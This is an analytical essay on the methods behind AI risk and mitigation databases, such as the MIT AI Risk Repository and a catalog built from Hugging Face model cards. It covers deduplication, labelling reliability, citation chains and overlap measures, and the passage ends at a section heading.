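True equal weighting of documents could greatly change the shares of rare subcategories. Conflict of Interest Protections has eight entries from three documents, or about 1% of the total. If six of the eight came from NIST and one each from the next two longest lists, its equal-weight share would be about 0.4%. If six came from SB 1047 and one each from the next two shortest lists, its share would be 5.6%. The 1% figure is therefore not enough to show that such a category is neglected, and Saeri and colleagues leave that question open.

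Equal weighting also makes labelling errors in short documents affect the shares more. Moving one SB 1047 entry to another category would change the equal-weight shares by about 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.04 points for a NIST entry. It makes sense to calculate both kinds of share and to be suspicious of any finding that appears in only one.

The published counts contain two small errors. The six subcategories of Transparency & Accountability add up to 173 entries, but the paper gives 171 for the category. The text also lists five subcategories as below 1% each, but three of them are slightly above 1%. Neither error affects the comparisons above.

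### The 2026 version

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's web summary of the database's first version, describes plans for a systematic review that would add peer-reviewed papers, other reports and expert advice. *Regulating AI* (2026), an outside study comparing US state policy with research on human-computer interaction, uses the MIT risk repository but not the mitigation database, partly because the database was still under development and partly because it mixes research with policy documents.

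The review is now complete. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, the team searched Scopus, Crossref and the preprint server arXiv, and screened over 12,000 records. It also asked 104 experts, who nominated 90 more documents. It accepted 47 documents, about half of them from 2025. As with the risk repository, the team left out lists about a single sector, type of system or risk.

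| | First version, 2025 | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| How the team found documents | Hand-picked | Systematic search and expert nominations |
| Documents | 13 | 47 |
| Mitigations | 831 | 2,206 |
| Mitigations per document | 64 | 47 |
| Labels | One of 23 subcategories | Domain, instrument, actor, lifecycle stage, risk addressed, risk management function |

Differences in granularity should distort the new version less. The NIST profile is still a source, but if it still supplies 203 entries, its share has fallen from 24% to 9%. Some distortion remains because the database still has one row per extracted mitigation and the sources still vary in detail.

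The new taxonomy replaces the 23 subcategories with separate labels for what a mitigation aims to achieve (its domain) and how it brings about change (its instrument). This removes a weakness of the first taxonomy, in which a category such as risk management overlapped with monitoring and disclosure. However, comparing category counts across the two versions requires relabelling the older entries.

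Language models helped to assign the labels, and the team checked the models' output against human reviewers. The Initiative's summary of the method gives no agreement figures and refers readers to the accompanying paper. Those figures matter more now than in 2025, when a person reviewed every label. If each entry has one label of each of the six kinds, there are 13,236 labels, and people may have checked only a sample.

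The label for "risk addressed" deserves the most caution. Of the 13 documents in the first version, seven linked their mitigations to risks explicitly, two did so implicitly, and four made no link. If a source does not name a risk, the label is the coder's inference about what its author had in mind. The team had the same difficulty with company documents. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found that 71 of the world's 100 largest companies reported at least one mitigation, but the companies gave so little detail that the team abandoned its plan to match each mitigation to a risk.

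### What language models got wrong

For the first version, the team tested whether language models could extract mitigations from documents. A model listed the mitigations it found in a document, and an author compared the list with their own manual extraction. The models sometimes invented mitigations, combined several into one, or left some out. The team concluded that they could not rely on models to automate extraction, and did it by hand.

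Omissions are the hardest of these errors to catch, because the reviewer has to read the whole document to find them, which uses up most of the time the model was supposed to save. A reviewer can catch an invented mitigation by looking for it in the source, and a combined one by comparing the row with the passage it came from. Someone who checks only the mitigations the model listed will catch many inventions but few omissions, so the database may be incomplete even if each row looks accurate.

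Models were more useful for suggesting labels. For each mitigation, a model recommended a subcategory with a reason, and an author accepted or changed the subcategory. The author could do this quickly because the mitigation, the definition and the reason were all in front of them. But people may accept a plausible suggestion that they would not have come up with themselves. The paper does not report what share of suggestions the authors changed, which would give some idea of how large this effect was.

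The test is weak evidence about language models in general. Saeri and colleagues describe it in a footnote, without naming a model or giving error rates. They also checked the output against a single author's extraction, which may itself have had omissions.

### Later tests with newer models

The company study contains a better-documented test, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Software first searched the documents of 200 large companies for 165 terms about AI and its risks and extracted the surrounding text, producing 7,085 passages. GPT-5.2 then judged whether the company acknowledged an AI risk in each passage. Human coders independently judged a random sample of 500 passages.

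| Who was compared | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and a human coder | 0.64 to 0.88 |
| Two human coders | 0.43 to 0.72 |

The ranges cover different pairs of coders. GPT-5.2 agreed with human coders at least as well as they agreed with one another, a much better result than one would expect from the 2025 footnote.

But GPT-5.2's task was also easier. It answered a yes-or-no question about short passages that the software had already separated, so it could not skip a chapter or merge two recommendations. The model was never given passages without any of the 165 terms, and the 500-passage sample could not be used to estimate how many acknowledgements the search had missed.

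*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski, 2026) used a similar method on 9,821 annual reports from UK listed companies and checked it against 474 human-annotated passages. The language models had high recall but only moderate agreement with people on labels. In the 2025 result, models were better at labelling than at extraction. The two results are compatible because the 2025 labels were suggestions that a person then reviewed, and because finding a relevant passage is easier than turning a whole document into a list of separate mitigations.

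Jaworski's results also show how much a count can depend on what qualifies as an entry. In 2025, 41.2% of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% contained a disclosure that Jaworski's pipeline classed as substantive. A database that included every report mentioning AI as a risk could be almost ten times larger than one that included only reports with substantive disclosures.

Research on literature reviews has produced similar results. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of findings on AI-assisted academic search, summarises evaluations of Elicit, a tool that extracts data from papers. Elicit's accuracy was imperfect and varied by field, and the wiki concludes that people should verify its output. The wiki also warns that writing prompts and checking results can cancel out the time saved.

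The 2025 finding is therefore probably too pessimistic about how well newer models can locate relevant text. But none of these tests asked a model to read a long policy document and return the correct list of separate mitigations, which is the task the 2025 team took over from the models. For that task, a model's list can help find what a person overlooked, but it should not replace reading the document.

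### How reliable is one person?

A person working alone also makes mistakes, and the mitigation database provides little evidence of how many. Several authors on the 2025 team checked one another's work for consistency, but the team published no measure of how much they agreed. The risk repository has no published measure of agreement either.

The kappas between human coders in the company study give a rough idea of how often people disagree. If each coder had answered yes for about half the passages, kappas of 0.43 to 0.72 would mean that two coders agreed on about 72% to 86% of them. The pair that agreed least would have disagreed about whether there was anything to record in more than a quarter of the passages. Two people extracting mitigations from a whole document would probably disagree more often, because they would also have to find the passages and decide how to divide them.

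Saeri and colleagues dealt with this in the company study by having a person review all the evidence for each company and each risk before making a final decision. This lets the reviewer correct an error in one passage by looking at the others. This approach works less well for a mitigation that appears only once in a source.

Checking one's own work helps less. For *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, one author assigned countermeasures to the 23 MIT subcategories, then audited the assignments twice and logged each correction with its date. The log is good practice because it lets others see what changed. Repeated passes will catch slips such as a mistyped code, but an author who has misunderstood a subcategory is likely to misunderstand it again.

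## The AI Model Risk Catalog: removing duplicates from 461,181 model cards

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected risks from the documentation that developers publish with their models, then merged equivalent ones, first with software and then by hand. Neither of the MIT databases has a published step for merging duplicate entries. The catalog's 2,863 entries are warnings that developers wrote about particular models, whereas most MIT entries are general categories that researchers proposed.

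### Model cards

A model card is a document that describes a model and how to use it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reproduces its standard headings, which cover basic details (such as the developer, version and licence), intended and out-of-scope uses, test and training data, performance, ethical considerations, and caveats.

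On Hugging Face, the model card serves as the model's home page, but the platform doesn't strictly require developers to complete it. Some software creates a card automatically, with "More information needed" under the headings. A program that searches only for headings will count such a card as having a risk section.

### From 461,181 cards to 2,863 entries

In July 2024 the team downloaded the records of 765,973 models, of which 461,181 had a card. They then used pattern-matching software to search for sections on risks, limitations, bias, ethical considerations, out-of-scope uses, misuse, responsibility and safety.

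| What the team counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Model cards | 461,181 |
| Cards with a risk-related section | 64,116 |
| Cards with actual risk information in that section | 9,668 |
| Cards left after removing identical sections | 2,672 |
| Distinct risks extracted from those cards | 3,588 |
| Entries in the final catalog | 2,863 |

The AI Model Risk Catalog reports that 96% of the 64,116 risk sections in the model cards were exact copies of another section. From each set of identical sections, the team kept the card with the most downloads.

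Most of the duplicates behind the 96% figure contained no risk information. The default template with nothing filled in appeared in 52,983 sections, about 86% of the copies. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same cards, instead described the duplication as developers copying from a small set of cards. Among the 9,668 cards with actual risk information, at least 72% repeated another card's text. The true share is probably higher, because some of the 2,672 "unique" sections contain no risks either. When the team processed the 267 most downloaded of these for *RiskRAG*, they found no risks in 52.

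Developers sometimes have good reason to copy a risk warning, since a model adapted from another usually inherits its biases and the original warning may still apply. But the catalog keeps only the most downloaded card among duplicates, so someone who looks up a less popular version may find nothing.

The paper also counts 37,401 risk mentions in all 9,668 cards with the copies left in, or almost four per card. This count is separate from the sequence above, and the team used it only to compare the risks developers mention with those from researchers and incidents.

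A separate count supports the low number of real warnings. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues examined 456,545 ready-to-use models on Hugging Face in June 2024 and, after removing placeholder text, found risk documentation for 2.2%. The catalog's 9,668 cards are 2.1% of all cards, a similar share even though the two teams selected models differently.

Removing templates also makes the decline in risk reporting steeper. Rao and colleagues report that the share of cards with a risk section fell from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024. The share with actual risk information fell from 13% or 16% to 2%. The 2022 figure is uncertain because the paper gives the number of risk sections that year as both 5,546 and 4,546. The share fell even though the number of cards with real warnings roughly doubled, because the total number of cards grew 14-fold.

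### Two automatic tests and a manual review

OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted the risks and rewrote each one in at most 20 words, as a verb, an object and, where needed, an explanation. One example in its instructions is "Underperforms on non-English languages." The standard form makes risks easier to compare than in the MIT repository, which keeps each source's wording, but GPT-4o could change a risk's meaning when rewriting it.

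After removing identical descriptions, the software compared the remaining ones in pairs. It treated two descriptions as duplicates if they passed both of these tests:

- Their fuzzy string score, which measures how closely the characters match on a scale from 0 to 100, was at least 75.
- Their embedding similarity was above 0.85. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings should have similar lists.

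It then kept the longer description and deleted the other. The embeddings came from BAAI's freely available model *bge-large-en-v1.5*. BAAI warns that similarity scores from this family of models mostly fall between about 0.6 and 1, so a threshold of 0.85 is less strict than it looks. It advises users to set a threshold from their own data, and Rao and colleagues calibrated both of their thresholds on 5% of their dataset.

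The team checked a sample and found that the automatic step had been only partly effective. The first author therefore read the risks in each MIT subcategory and removed those that closely resembled another, keeping the most informative version. The second author checked every removal. They kept risks that added a detail, such as a particular dataset.

This review appears to account for the drop from 3,588 entries to 2,863. If so, the reviewers judged about one in five of the risks that the software had left in to be duplicates. Some duplicates probably remain, because the reviewers worked through one subcategory at a time and would not have compared two versions of a risk that GPT-4o had put in different subcategories.

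### A wrong merge and a missed merge

Suppose the software has to compare three privacy risks. A is an example from the RiskRAG paper, while B and C are invented:

| | Description |
|---|---|
| A | Violates privacy rights by disclosing sensitive personal data |
| B | Leaks private information |
| C | Violates privacy rights by collecting sensitive personal data without consent |

A and B describe the same risk, but C describes a different one from A, since a company can collect data without consent and never disclose it. The string scores below use the simplest formula, which doubles the number of characters that match in order and divides the result by the total number of characters in both descriptions. The embedding similarities are assumed values.

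| Pair | String score | Embedding similarity | What the rule does | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40 | 0.88 | Keeps both | Merge |
| A and C | 81 | 0.92 | Merges them | Keep both |

The rule gets both pairs wrong. It keeps C and deletes A because C is longer. B is now the only entry about leaks, and it describes the risk more vaguely than A did. It remains only because the rule failed to merge it with A. A reviewer who reads B and C will correctly judge them to be different and have no reason to suspect that A existed.

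Moving the thresholds doesn't solve the problem:

| Change | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the string threshold to 85 | Still separate (wrong) | Separate (right) |
| Lower the string threshold to 35 | Merged (right) | Still merged (wrong) |
| Raise the similarity threshold to 0.95 | Still separate (wrong) | Separate (right) |
| Lower the similarity threshold to 0.80 | Still separate (wrong) | Still merged (wrong) |

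No combination of thresholds gets both pairs right, because the pair that should stay separate scores higher on both tests. A string threshold of 35 would also let through many unrelated sentences, so the result would depend almost entirely on the embeddings.

A team that plans a manual review should therefore set its thresholds high, because reviewers can find duplicates the software missed but can't restore an entry that is no longer on the list. Requiring a pair to pass both tests was sensible for the same reason. The paper doesn't report how many merges were wrong, and an outsider would need the list of deleted descriptions to find out.

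A different embedding model might have been better at finding duplicates. For RiskRAG, Rao and colleagues tested four ways of finding similar model cards, to see how many of a card's known risks they could recover from ten similar ones. The model they later used for deduplication had a recall of 0.66, while the other three methods each reached 0.75, including one that only compares words and pairs of words. This is only weak evidence, because finding related cards is a different task from spotting duplicate sentences.

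### What a sample of 50 can show

The team checked GPT-4o's extraction on 50 cards and its category labels on 50 risks. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method, which suits small samples:

| Check | Agreement with people | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction, 50 cards | 90% (45 of 50) | 79% to 96% |
| Labels, 50 risks | 84% (42 of 50) | 71% to 92% |

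Across the whole catalog, the range for labels means that people would have chosen a different category for between 240 and 820 of the 2,863 entries. The team would have needed to check about 570 risks to narrow the range to three percentage points either way. The ranges also assume that the samples were random. If the samples overlapped with the examples the team used to improve its prompts, the true agreement could be lower.

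The team then reviewed every label in the catalog and judged fewer than 1% to be wrong, compared with 16% disagreement in the earlier check. The two checks probably measured different things. Reviewers may accept plausible suggestions, as with the mitigation labels, and many risks have more than one plausible label because MIT's categories overlap. The team also tried the same prompt on MIT's own entries, with similar accuracy.

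The choice of taxonomy affects how risks are distributed across categories, even when the same model classifies them. Using MIT's seven domains, GPT-4o put 44% of the catalog's risks under discrimination and toxicity. It put more than 62% in the similar category of DeepMind's taxonomy, which has no category for failures of AI systems themselves.

### What developers, researchers and news reports emphasise

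Rao and colleagues compared the 37,401 developer mentions with 967 entries from an early copy of the MIT repository and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database:

| MIT domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus AI system failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
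| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers mostly write about risks they can observe when testing a model. Their entries range from the very specific, such as "biases toward anime female characters", to the nearly useless, such as "makes mistakes". Researchers write much more about harm to society, which seldom produces a single newsworthy event. Rao and colleagues reasonably treat this focus as foresight rather than misplaced concern.

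Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15% of incidents, but all forms of malicious use together make up only 4% of the risks developers mention. For researchers, the share is 17%. That looks closer to the incident figure, but it also covers cyberattacks and weapons, which hardly appear among the incidents. The team concludes that both groups overlook fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

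The gap for developers is too large to be a labelling error, but "blind spot" may be too strong. Someone who publishes a model that sorts product reviews has little reason to warn about deepfake scams. Fraud's share also shrinks when developers divide bias into many types on their cards, a problem that also affects entry counts in the MIT repository. Counting the cards that mention fraud at all would be a fairer test, especially for models that generate images, speech or text.

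The evidence about researchers is weaker because people labelled the MIT entries, whereas GPT-4o labelled the incidents. When GPT-4o relabelled the MIT entries, it most often moved them into malicious use and misinformation. These domains' shares of incidents are five and seven percentage points larger than their shares of the MIT entries, and the difference in labelling may explain part of those gaps.

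The developer figures also include copied warnings, which is questionable. Rao and colleagues defend this by arguing that the same risk can appear in several papers or news reports. That is true of the MIT repository, but they counted each incident once, however many of the database's 4,406 reports described it, whereas a warning that 500 developers copied counts 500 times. Readers can't tell from the paper how much this matters, because it gives the same main percentages, 44% and 37%, for the 37,401 mentions and for the deduplicated catalog. The team may have used one set of figures for both.

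The developers who write warnings are not typical either. Chakraborti and colleagues looked at 789 open-source models on a public leaderboard and found that higher-scoring models were less likely to have risk documentation. The catalog may therefore cover some of the most capable open models least.

### Model cards since July 2024

The catalog covers only a small part of what is on Hugging Face today. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) counted 2.94 million public models, nearly four times as many as in July 2024, so about three-quarters of them must be newer than the catalog. For the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, an automated tool rated the model-card documentation 19.5% complete on average. That score can't be compared with the 2% from 2024, because it also covers items unrelated to risk, such as evaluation results.

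Smaller studies found gaps too. *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched 18 popular cards for keywords and found text about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 varied cards and found that about 65% covered safety evaluation and 60% covered bias, but seldom in depth. None of the three studies extracted individual risks, so they can't show whether developers now write more about fraud.

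The risks that developers emphasized changed between the 2022 and 2024 cards. Rao and colleagues report that the share of malicious-use risks rose fourfold and the share of privacy and security risks rose sixfold. However, the 2022 version of the catalog has only 474 risks, so these increases start from about five malicious-use entries and two or three privacy and security entries.

Model cards also leave out the experiences of people who use the models. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to select 575,000 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 as being about AI harms. They sorted the harms into 12 categories and 47 subcategories without starting from an existing taxonomy. These include harms that a developer testing a model would be unlikely to notice, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. The collection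 needs further filtering. When two researchers checked 50 of the selected posts, only 70% were about AI harms, and with a sample that small the true figure could plausibly be from 56% to 81%.

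## A citation chain followed: DeepMind's language-model taxonomy and its descendants

Unlike that collection of Reddit posts, most lists of AI risks borrow from earlier lists. This creates citation chains, in which each document takes a claim or category from one before it. A risk that appears in ten linked documents may have ten pieces of evidence behind it, or one, or none. The MIT AI Risk Repository contains several of these chains, and one of the easiest to follow began at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in December 2021.

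### Three papers and their descendants

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks, drawing on computer science, linguistics and the social sciences. *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) revised the list and separated observed risks from anticipated ones. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues merged the 2021 list with later work to cover systems that produce images and sound as well as text. They state that they wanted a basis for mapping existing safety tests and were not "presenting a novel research artefact".

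All three papers are among MIT's 74 documents. Slattery and colleagues started from the 2022 version partly because the three papers were so widely cited. By November 2025, the 2021 paper had 1,106 citations on Google Scholar, the 2022 paper had 668 and the 2023 paper had 139. Wide citation is a sensible reason to adopt a vocabulary, since many readers already know it, but it isn't evidence that the categories are right. A popular repository built on those categories will also bring the papers more citations.

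Some researchers took the categories directly from DeepMind. According to Rao and colleagues, in 2023 Derczynski and colleagues used the 2021 version to sort a starter set of language-model risks, and in 2024 Velázquez and colleagues used DeepMind's categories to classify incidents. Others took them from MIT. *RiskNet* labels news incidents with MIT's subdomains, as does MIT's own AI Incident Tracker, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Researchers have also used MIT's categories to sort the risks that companies disclose in filings and to structure a survey of experts.

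Some descendants have since entered the repository. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) built on the DeepMind taxonomy and on a taxonomy of harms by Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues. The Li and Abercrombie papers are now both among the 74 documents.

This affects MIT's counts of how many documents mention a risk. Twelve documents, or 16%, mention unequal performance across groups, such as a model that works worse in some languages. Three of the twelve are the DeepMind papers, and a fourth is the paper by Li and colleagues. Counting these four as one document would lower the share to about 13%. For a common risk such as unfair discrimination, which 63% of documents mention, the same change would shift the share by less than two percentage points. Linked documents therefore distort the figures for rare risks most, and people cite those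 figures when they look for neglected topics.

The DeepMind papers are only one source of repetition. Of the 74 documents, 27 are literature reviews, which by design restate what others have written.

### The evidence behind three of the categories

MIT's supplement reproduces the 2022 taxonomy with its observed and anticipated labels. The two groups turn out to be the same size:

| Area of risk in the 2022 taxonomy | Observed | Anticipated |
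|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | 4 | 0 |
| Information hazards | 1 | 1 |
| Misinformation harms | 2 | 0 |
| Malicious uses | 1 | 3 |
| Human-computer interaction harms | 1 | 3 |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

The MIT database has no column for whether a risk has been observed or only predicted. Unless the quoted description mentions it, a user can't tell that DeepMind's taxonomy had evidence of language models producing hate speech but only predicted that people would use them for surveillance. Adding the column would take little work for sources that make the distinction, and it would be more informative than the number of documents.

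**Privacy leaks** had experimental evidence from the start. The 2021 taxonomy cites *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and checked 1,800 passages that the model appeared to have memorised. They confirmed that it had memorised 604 of them, some of which contained real people's names and contact details. This showed that models can leak personal data, but not that anyone had been harmed.

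MIT's description of the privacy subdomain cites five documents for the claim that models memorise and leak such data. One is the 2021 DeepMind paper, and two others are literature surveys, judging by their titles. The number of citations can overstate the support for the claim, because reporting Carlini's experiment in a survey doesn't add evidence the way a second extraction experiment on a different model would.

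**Overreliance** had weaker support. The 2022 taxonomy lists it as an anticipated risk, on the reasoning that people who think of a chatbot as human-like will trust it too much. There were some relevant experiments. In one that the 2021 paper drew on, Carolin Ischen and colleagues found that people saw a human-like chatbot as more human than a machine-like one, which made them worry less about privacy and disclose more information. The result did not hold in a comparison between the human-like chatbot and an ordinary website.

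The comparison with a website suggests that a clumsy chatbot may put people off, which is different from a human-like one drawing them out. MIT's description of overreliance omits both the experiment and this qualification. It cites the 2021 and 2022 DeepMind papers for the claim that human-like systems can make users more likely to accept advice and disclose personal information. A reader could easily mistake the two papers for separate findings, although the second is a revision of the first.

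More recent evidence comes from outside the citation chain. For instance, the Reddit posts about losing an AI companion are first-hand accounts of attachment. They support the claim that people become dependent on chatbots, but not the claim that this dependence makes them reveal secrets.

Fraud was also only an anticipated risk in 2022, but it has since occurred. Scams and manipulation were common among the incidents that Rao and colleagues classified from the AI Incident Database. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) names deepfake scams as a typical kind of incident in that database.

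These incidents do not quite confirm the original prediction, because it was about text from language models and many of the scams use cloned voices and faces. MIT widened the category to AI in general when it adapted the taxonomy, so the incidents support MIT's version better than DeepMind's. Unlike most later authors, Li and colleagues added evidence to the categories they borrowed. They measured how often each type of harm appeared in 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI.

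In all three cases, the new evidence came from experiments, incident reports or users' descriptions of their experiences. Later frameworks could bring this evidence together, but they added no evidence by listing the risk again.

### Yampolskiy's pathways and the causal categories

MIT's causal categories have a shorter history, which begins with Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). The paper sought to classify the ways an AI system could become malevolent. Yampolskiy thought the familiar plot in which a machine becomes self-aware and rebels was probably the least likely. In a follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), he argued that the most dangerous AI would be one that somebody made malevolent on purpose, because its designer could include every other kind of safety problem.

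The taxonomy is based on an argument about what is possible. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) points out that Yampolskiy aimed to cover every path to a dangerous system, regardless of how likely it was or how much damage it would do. That is a reasonable aim for a checklist, but it means that a category's existence is not evidence of how often anything in it happens.

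Slattery and colleagues picked this taxonomy because it was simple, comprehensive, well defined and highly cited. The last reason is the weakest, since the taxonomy ranks among the repository's 20 most cited documents mainly because it is old. It had 138 citations by November 2025, or about 15 a year, the lowest annual rate of the 20.

The meaning of the categories also changed. MIT's first version treated an AI that becomes dangerous on its own as an unintentional cause. The current definition of intent refers to pursuing a goal, and an AI system can have a goal. In the current database, 51% of the entries about AI pursuing its own goals are labeled "AI" and "intentional".

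Sidhu and colleagues call MIT's causal taxonomy perhaps the most prominent one for classifying the causes of incidents. The scheme began as a way to think about malevolent machines and is now used on cases where nobody suspects malevolence, such as a faulty medical transcript. The revised categories can handle such cases, but Yampolskiy's argument doesn't justify using them this way. The justification has to come from tests of whether coders can apply the labels consistently.

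### How claims change as people copy them

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (BMJ, 2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced how citations spread the claim that the protein beta amyloid damages the muscles of people with the disease inclusion body myositis. He mapped 242 papers and the citations between them. Among the early papers with original data, those that supported the claim received 94% of the citations, while the six that weakened or contradicted it received 6%. Reviews with no new data then spread the claim further.

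Greenberg also found papers that turned hypotheses into facts, altered what a source had reported, or cited sources with no relevant content. All three problems occur in MIT's descriptions of its subdomains:

| MIT's description | What the source can support |
|---|---|
| Samsung employees leaked company secrets by using ChatGPT, with the 2021 DeepMind paper as one of two sources | The paper came out about a year before ChatGPT, so it can't describe the leak |
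| AI advances "have provided malicious actors with powerful tools" for cyberattacks, with the 2022 DeepMind paper as one of seven sources | The paper lists help with writing malicious code as an anticipated risk |
| A company used AI to "develop 40,000 chemical nerve agents in less than six hours" | The software proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as likely to be toxic, and the researchers made none of them |

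The Samsung error is probably a slip, since the other source dates from 2023 and could describe the leak. The sentence on cyberattacks is much easier to defend today than in 2022, but the defense relies on evidence from later attacks and tests rather than a prediction. The nerve-agent error is the most serious, because designing a molecule on a computer is far easier than making a weapon. Slattery and colleagues cite a magazine article for the claim. The original paper, by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes a computer exercise whose results included the nerve agent VX.

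These errors are all in the summaries that MIT's team wrote, not in the 1,725 entries, which keep each source's wording. Policymakers who want a quick account of a risk are more likely to read the summaries than the entries.

Greenberg could count the papers that contradicted the claim, but MIT's repository doesn't allow a similar count. Its rules admit only frameworks of risks, so they would exclude a document that concludes a risk is small or unreal. The repository therefore shows whether people have listed a risk, but not whether anyone disputes it.

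Small errors about the repository are now appearing in papers that cite it. Richards and colleagues list "MIT's AI Risk Repository" among incident databases, but their footnote links to MIT's separate AI Incident Tracker. *RiskNet* also groups the repository with incident collections, and in one place gives the AI Incident Database the MIT repository's reference number. Rao and colleagues report 967 risks from 43 frameworks, but the first version had 777 risks from 43 frameworks. They probably combined the number of rows in a later download with the number of documents in the original paper.

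Rao and colleagues also mix up where the taxonomies came from. They credit Yampolskiy with three axes (entity, intentionality and timing), but those are MIT's revision of his table of stages and causes. They use "the DeepMind taxonomy" for the 2021, 2022 and 2023 papers in different passages, and they say MIT extended the 2021 version, although it used the 2022 version.

Golpayegani and colleagues give the right institution, number of risks and number of frameworks for the repository. Most of the errors in citing it are harmless. Calling it an incident database is the only one that could mislead people, because they might take 1,725 descriptions of possible harm for 1,725 harmful events.

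### How much a repeated listing is worth

A simple calculation shows why copying weakens the evidence. Suppose that authors who judge for themselves list an important risk 80% of the time and an unimportant one 40% of the time. A single listing then doubles the odds that the risk is important, because 80% is twice 40%. The effect of three listings depends on what the second and third authors did:

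| Second and third authors | Effect of three listings on the odds |
|---|---|
| Both judge for themselves | Multiplied by 8 |
| Each copies the first list 70% of the time and otherwise judges alone | Multiplied by about 2.6 |
| Both always copy | Multiplied by 2 |

In the middle row, an author who sees an important risk on the first list will include it 94% of the time (70% by copying, plus 80% of the remaining 30%). For an unimportant risk, the figure is 82%. Because the two figures are so close, each extra listing raises the odds that a risk is important by only about 15%. The percentages are invented, but the result holds whenever copying is common.

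Researchers who compare medical reviews have a measure of overlap that works for risk lists too. Dawid Pieper and colleagues proposed the corrected covered area in 2014 to show how far several reviews rely on the same studies:

corrected covered area = (N − r) / (rc − r)

In this formula, c is the number of lists, r is the number of different risks across all of them, and N is the total number of risks with repeats included. The numerator is the number of repeat appearances, and the denominator is what that number would be if every list contained every risk. Three lists of 10 risks with 15 different risks between them give (30 − 15) / (45 − 15), or 50%. With only two lists, the formula gives the same result as Jaccard similarity.

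The measure can be applied to the DeepMind papers using MIT's table of which document mentions which subdomain. The 2021 and 2022 papers cover the same 13 subdomains. The 2021 count includes discrimination, which the paper discusses but the table leaves unmarked. The 2023 paper covers the same 13 and adds pollution of the information ecosystem and AI pursuing its own goals. Together, the three papers make 41 mentions of 15 subdomains, which gives an overlap of 26 out of a possible 30, or 87%.

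A fair comparison needs three documents of similar breadth by unrelated authors. Thilo Hagendorff's 2024 review of the ethics of generative AI and a 2022 governance framework by Bernd Wirtz and colleagues each cover 14 subdomains, and a 2024 framework from a Chinese national standards committee covers 15. Together the three documents mention 20 different subdomains, which gives an overlap of 58%. Picking the same number of subdomains at random for each document would still give an overlap of about 46%.

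The DeepMind papers therefore overlap far more than unrelated documents, which overlap only slightly more than they would by chance. The comparison is rough, since another trio could give a different figure and MIT's subdomains are broad enough for two documents to share one while describing different risks. The overlap also can't show which document copied which. It is still a useful warning sign, and anyone who quotes the number of documents behind a risk could calculate it in a few minutes.

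MIT found Yampolskiy's paper by searching through references and citations. This method probably increases the overlap, because it was more likely to find frameworks that borrowed from others than frameworks written in isolation, which would have been better evidence of independent agreement.

### Copying or real agreement?

Experts may repeat a risk because they agree about it. Authors who borrow a category have usually thought about whether to keep it, and some of them know the subject well. Scientists also learn most of what they know from other people's work, and their agreement still has value. This is a reason to give weight to the borrowers' judgement, but not to count each of them as a new source.

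Slattery and colleagues could also argue that they set out to record the literature, including its repetition, and that removing the 2021 and 2023 DeepMind papers would have hidden what changed between versions. This is a good defence of the database, but readers go wrong when they treat the number of documents that mention a risk as a measure of how much it matters.

Shared oddities are the best sign that authors copied rather than agreed independently, because two authors who merely think alike are unlikely to choose the same unusual example, follow the same order or make the same mistake. Software could search MIT's quoted descriptions for these oddities. Dates would also help. Authors who add a risk soon after an experiment or a major incident are probably responding to it, while those who add it after a popular taxonomy appears are more likely to be borrowing.

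A more direct test would be to ask experts to list the risks they consider important before seeing any taxonomy, then compare their lists with MIT's. The categories from the Reddit study offer something close to this for ordinary users, since someone could match them to MIT's 24 and see which appear in both.

The most useful check, and the one that would take the most work, is to trace every citation in each subdomain back to its origin and count the separate observations, experiments and arguments there. For privacy leaks, Carlini's experiment would count once, however many of the 74 documents mention it.

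## Tests of whether coders agree on the 24 MIT risk categories

Counting the independent evidence behind a risk only works if coders put all of that evidence in the same category. In the MIT AI Risk Repository, one person chose the label for each entry. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested whether independent users can categorise new risks reliably, and recommend a study with coders from outside their team.

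Since 2025, several teams have applied the MIT categories to company documents, news reports and the repository's own entries, and measured how well coders agreed. Most compared a language model's labels with a person's. None had two outside people label the same repository entries, so no one has yet done the study that Slattery and colleagues recommend.

### One entry with three defensible labels

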